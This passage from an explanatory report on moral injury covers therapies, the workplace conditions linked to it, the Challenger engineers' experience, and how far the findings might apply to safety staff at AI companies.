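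Two of the engineers also describe things that helped. Allan McDonald, their supervisor, said that working on the successful redesign "turned out to be the best therapy in the world". Michigan Public reports that he led the redesign, which Boisjoly disputes. Ebeling found some relief only in 2016, when hundreds of radio listeners wrote to him and two people who had ignored the warnings told him he had done his job. He died three weeks after a reporter read him a NASA statement praising his courage.

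### Treatments and changes at work

Therapies for moral injury have had few rigorous tests. Some therapists use existing PTSD treatments, such as cognitive processing therapy, in which patients examine beliefs like "I am unforgivable". Croak and colleagues warn that these may not fully resolve guilt about a real moral failing. Other therapists have designed treatments specifically for moral injury. These have shown promise with soldiers, but there is little evidence for them in other occupations. *Moral injury prevention and intervention* cites a review of treatment studies published from 2015 to 2022. The reviewers could not tell which treatment works best because so many of the studies were poor.

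*Moral Injury, Chaplaincy and Mental Health Provider Approaches to Treatment*, a review of 35 studies, includes one in which 33 American veterans who had already finished a PTSD treatment took part in eight two-hour group sessions of acceptance and commitment therapy. This therapy teaches people to live by their values without first getting rid of painful thoughts. The veterans' average PTSD score fell from 45.1 to 40.5. Their score for perceived transgressions fell from 17.2 to 14.9 but then rose again, and their shame did not change. The study had no untreated group, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement would have happened anyway.

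Another approach is a self-forgiveness workbook, tested with 102 university students who had wronged somebody. Afterwards they condemned themselves less, and those who thought their offence was serious improved most. The workbook might suit somebody like the invented tester Nadia, who signed a misleading summary, but it would not have helped Boisjoly, who did not think he had done anything that needed forgiving.

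Employers can also change some of the conditions linked to moral injury. In one study that Croak and colleagues describe, health workers who had a less supportive workplace at the outset scored higher for moral injury three months later. Another found more moral injury where staff had little control over their work and where targets came before ethical values. *Moral injury and mental health in healthcare workers* (Purcell, Bertenthal and colleagues, 2024) also linked it to conditions that managers could change in American veterans' hospitals. But these studies observed existing workplaces, so they do not prove that making a hospital more supportive would reduce moral injury. Peer support and regular sessions for discussing hard cases look promising, though mostly in small evaluations, and Croak and colleagues call for large randomised trials.

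They also suggest preparing people for failure. The simulated patient in a resuscitation class usually survives, but most people whose hearts stop outside hospital die, and a student who expects to save everyone may take the first death as a personal failure. An AI company could similarly tell recruits how often its safety staff have asked for a delay and how often they got one. This would take little time or money, and compiling the figures would be useful even to a company that then found them too embarrassing to share.

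### How far this applies to AI companies

The biggest difference is that the harm AI safety staff fear has mostly not happened. A researcher who signs off a rushed test, for example, has not seen anyone die. The Swedish veterans' study suggests that this should weaken the effect considerably. Of 125 veterans who had been through a potentially morally injurious event but no traumatic one (roughly, one involving death, serious injury or sexual violence), none screened positive for moral injury. Given the size of the group, the true rate is unlikely to be above about 3%. When a single event was both traumatic and morally injurious, the rate was about 5%.

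But two findings suggest that seeing the harm up close may not be essential. McNally found a fair number of cases of moral injury among animal care workers, who also work far from any battlefield, though euthanasia may well be traumatic. Among health workers in the pandemic, moral injury was less strongly linked to depression and anxiety in samples where more staff treated COVID-19 patients directly.

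Worry about future harm can also continue indefinitely. Ebeling was frantic on the drive to work, hours before the launch. If Challenger had returned safely, he would have had some relief, at least until the next cold-weather launch. A tester who fears that a model could help someone build a biological weapon has no similar point of relief, because the model stays in use. The tester would also find it hard to win the argument. Russell says that NASA in effect asked the engineers to prove that the rocket would fail, which was impossible, and each earlier flight that landed safely had made the leaks look more acceptable. Each AI release that does no visible harm could weaken the next objection in the same way.

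Good pay and the freedom to change jobs should reduce the strain. Losing income and a career is a large part of what whistleblowers describe, and an experienced safety researcher can often find similar work elsewhere. Anyone who speaks out has less of this protection. Boisjoly believed that NASA tried to blackball him from the whole industry. Freedom to leave can also make guilt worse, because an engineer who stayed for the salary finds it harder than a soldier does to believe that he had no choice.

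Many safety staff took the job because they were worried about the dangers of AI, so a broken promise can hurt them more, for the reasons Thompson and Bunderson described. The same motive could also protect those who expected resistance when they joined. Croak and colleagues report some evidence that overly optimistic expectations raise the risk of moral injury, so the most vulnerable recruits may be those who believed an executive's assurance that safety would always come first.

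The findings about employers probably apply best to AI safety staff. Unsupportive managers, ignored warnings and isolation after speaking up can hurt people whether or not a disaster follows, and safety staff can face all three. The link with wanting to leave should therefore apply to them better than the link with PTSD, which depends more on trauma. Rates of moral injury from hospitals and armies should not be applied to AI companies.

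A weaker effect would also be hard to detect. A survey needs about 85 people to have a good chance of finding a correlation of 0.30, but about 400 to find one of 0.14. The larger sample is slightly more than the number of full-time safety staff Olson counted at four leading AI companies.
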